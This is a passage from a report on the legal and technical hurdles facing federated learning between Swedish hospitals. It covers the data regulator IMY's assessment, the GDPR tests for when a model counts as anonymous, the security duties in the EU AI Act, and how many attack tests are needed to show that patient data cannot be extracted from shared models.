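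Encryption would not have solved the problem IMY identified, because the two providers could still attack each other through the shared model. Brännvall and colleagues also describe a more drastic design in which an outside company runs an encrypted copy of the finished model and the hospitals delete their own copies. The hospitals could then submit encrypted questions but not examine the weights, which would make attacks harder but require much more computing.

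In their poster *Research on Practical Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, Forsgren and Brännvall (2026) call encrypted aggregation practical but say that no single technique protects against every type of attack. They recommend combining secure aggregation with differential privacy.

### The end of the project and the change in Sweden

Valadi and colleagues report that the project ended without an extension because of IMY's conclusion. They were well placed to know, since one of them works at AI Sweden and another worked there in 2023. But IMY's report records only that the partners found its guidance valuable for their continued work.

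Valadi's team also writes that IMY was worried about gradient inversion, but IMY's report does not mention that attack. The team's retest found gradient inversion improbable for modern image models. That finding would not have answered IMY's objection, because it does not show whether a fellow hospital could use membership inference on a table of heart failure patients.

Swedish policy has since become more favourable to such projects. In 2026, IMY published guidance on trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that protect data during computation. The guidance came from a sandbox with Volvo Group, Ericsson and the security company CanaryBit. In *Sweden's Data Protection Authority Issues Landmark GDPR Guidance on Trusted Execution Environments* (2026), the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that promotes the technology, calls the guidance a significant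 step forward.

*En stärkt förmåga till modern datadelning* (Utredningen om integritetsfrämjande teknik i förvaltningen, June 2026), a government inquiry's report, urges public bodies to make more use of privacy-enhancing technology, including federated learning, and treats such technology as a safeguard of the kind the GDPR requires. It notes that the 2022 pilot did not combine federated learning with other techniques, and that doing so might have changed IMY's conclusions. It also proposes that the National Board of Health and Welfare explore differential privacy in health care.

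These are proposals, and they do not remove the obstacle the two providers faced. The inquiry stresses that the technology creates no right to share data, which has to come from another law, such as the secrecy act. Its priorities for new services do not include federated learning. It wants the tax agency to build a shared service for secure multi-party computation, in which several organisations calculate a joint result without seeing each other's data.

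IMY has not become permissive in every case. In *Vidarebehandling av personuppgifter i vårdnadsärenden för att träna en AI-modell* (2025), it thought that training a model on child custody files probably did not count as a statistical purpose. A statistical purpose would have made reusing the files easier to justify.

Norway's regulator had faced a similar problem in 2022, when banks wanted to train a model together to detect money laundering. The banks would take turns training the model and check for data leaks after each turn. According to the Swedish inquiry, the regulator judged the risk of someone reconstructing personal data from the models to be low, but hard to assess because the technology was new.

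### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. Under its recital 26, whether someone is identifiable depends on all the methods that anyone is reasonably likely to use to identify them, taking into account the cost and time required. IMY did not fully analyse the weights in this way, and European authorities have since given more guidance on how to do so.

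In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities, adopted Opinion 28/2024 on AI models. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the risk that someone could extract that data directly from the model or obtain it through queries is insignificant, and the developer must be able to demonstrate this. The Board expects authorities to look at how the developer chose and reduced the data, how it trained the model, and how well the model withstood tests such as membership inference and reconstruction.

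Showing that the risk of a leak is "insignificant" is easier than ruling a leak out, but it still requires evidence, and the opinion sets no numerical threshold. The Swedish inquiry notes that no general guidelines exist for testing whether a model resists such attacks. It warns that this uncertainty may lead organisations to degrade their data more than necessary or share nothing.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a related question in *EDPS v SRB* on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It passed some to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and only the agency could link the codes to people. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU bodies, objected that the agency had not told the contributors that Deloitte would receive their comments.

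The court held that coded data is personal data for a recipient only if that recipient can reasonably identify the people concerned. But the agency's duty to inform contributors depended on whether the comments were personal data for the agency itself when it collected them. They were, so it had to name Deloitte as a recipient even if Deloitte could not identify anyone.

The ruling concerned comments, not model weights, so it applies to federated learning only by analogy. It would help most when the recipient is a server operator that has no patient records and sees only a masked sum. It would help less when the recipient is another hospital, which has named records, suitable training data and perhaps some of the same patients. Even if the recipient could identify nobody, the sending hospital might still have to tell its patients where the updates go, a duty that IMY left out of its review.

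A contract that bans hospitals from attacking each other's updates would support an argument for anonymity but might not be enough. In the 2016 *Breyer* case, the court treated visitors' internet addresses as potentially personal data for a website operator. German law did not let the internet provider give the identifying details directly to the operator, but the operator could lawfully obtain them through the authorities after a cyberattack.

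### Security duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds requirements for the finished product. Diagnostic software is usually "high-risk" under the Act, because the rules for medical devices require an independent body to assess it. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their developers must take measures against poisoned training data, manipulated inputs and "confidentiality attacks". The Act doesn't define the term, but membership inference and reconstruction are obvious examples.

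The same article requires both accuracy and security, so a developer that added enough noise to stop every attack could still fail to comply if the model then missed too many melanomas.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, which would normally include diagnostic software. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, so it might never cover a pilot like the Swedish one.

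The delay does not affect the GDPR, which already requires hospitals to secure patient data appropriately and to assess the impact on patients before any processing likely to pose a high risk to them. Large-scale training on health records would normally require such an assessment.

### Evidence that extraction is unlikely

A hospital arguing that its updates and model are anonymous would have to make the case separately for each recipient, because each has different information.

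| Recipient | What it can study | Evidence the hospital would need |
|---|---|---|
| Server operator | Each update, or only the sum under secure aggregation | Gradient inversion attacks, with learned priors, on real updates from the smallest hospital |
| Another hospital | The combined model after every round | At least three hospitals in the federation, and attacks on the combined updates of the others |
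| User of the finished model | The model's answers, and sometimes its weights | Membership inference results for each patient |

The tests should use the network, image size and number of training steps that the hospitals will use. A failed attack on a different network is poor evidence that theirs is safe, because small design changes can determine whether a network leaks. Valadi's feasibility probe can't yet replace these tests for dermoscopic images at their usual size. Valadi and colleagues report that at 224 by 224 pixels, their random comparison directions were too weak to compete with the true one, even for networks that resisted the attack.

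The number of test images also matters. If an attack would succeed on a share $p$ of images, the chance that it fails on all $n$ randomly chosen test images is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If an attack fails on all $n$ images tested, its true success rate could plausibly still be as high as about $3/n$. At that rate, $n$ straight failures would have a 5% chance of happening. After 300 failures, for example, the true rate could still be 1%, or about 186 of the 18,597 training images in FLamby's skin-lesion task. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the attack would have to fail on about 30,000 images in a row, and the result would apply only to that attack.

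The Swedish inquiry holds that the remaining risk may be acceptable even when some attacks succeed, because testers run thousands of attempts under ideal conditions and a few will always work. This is reasonable if the successes are scattered at random, but less so if they always expose the same patients, as Knolle's audit suggests they might. Five successes in 10,000 attempts could mean that five patients were each exposed once, or that one patient was exposed all five times.

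Another option is the "motivated intruder" test, which the UK's privacy regulator recommends for anonymised data. A competent person without specialist skills tries to identify people from public sources, without hacking or committing other crimes. The test would be too easy to pass here, because the Swedish providers described a specialist attacker with two weeks to work and hospital records for comparison. Before sharing a model, a hospital could run more demanding attacks with LeakPro, an open-source tool that Hoseini and Östman presented in *Can Shared Models Keep Secrets Safe?* (2025).

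Differential privacy can provably protect against future attacks as well, provided that the privacy budget, ε, is small enough. The inquiry reports that Israel used ε = 9.98 when it released synthetic birth records, and that the US Census Bureau used 19.61 for the 2020 census. These are weak guarantees, although a hospital could cite them as precedents. At ε = 9.98, an attacker who initially sees a 1% chance that someone's record was included could in principle become 99.5% certain.

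If the evidence falls short, the hospital has to treat its updates as personal data and find a legal basis for sharing them. In Sweden, that would mean finding a provision that lifts patient secrecy or asking patients to waive it. Asking is realistic when hospitals recruit patients as they arrive, as the six German hospitals did, but much harder when a study uses thousands of old records.
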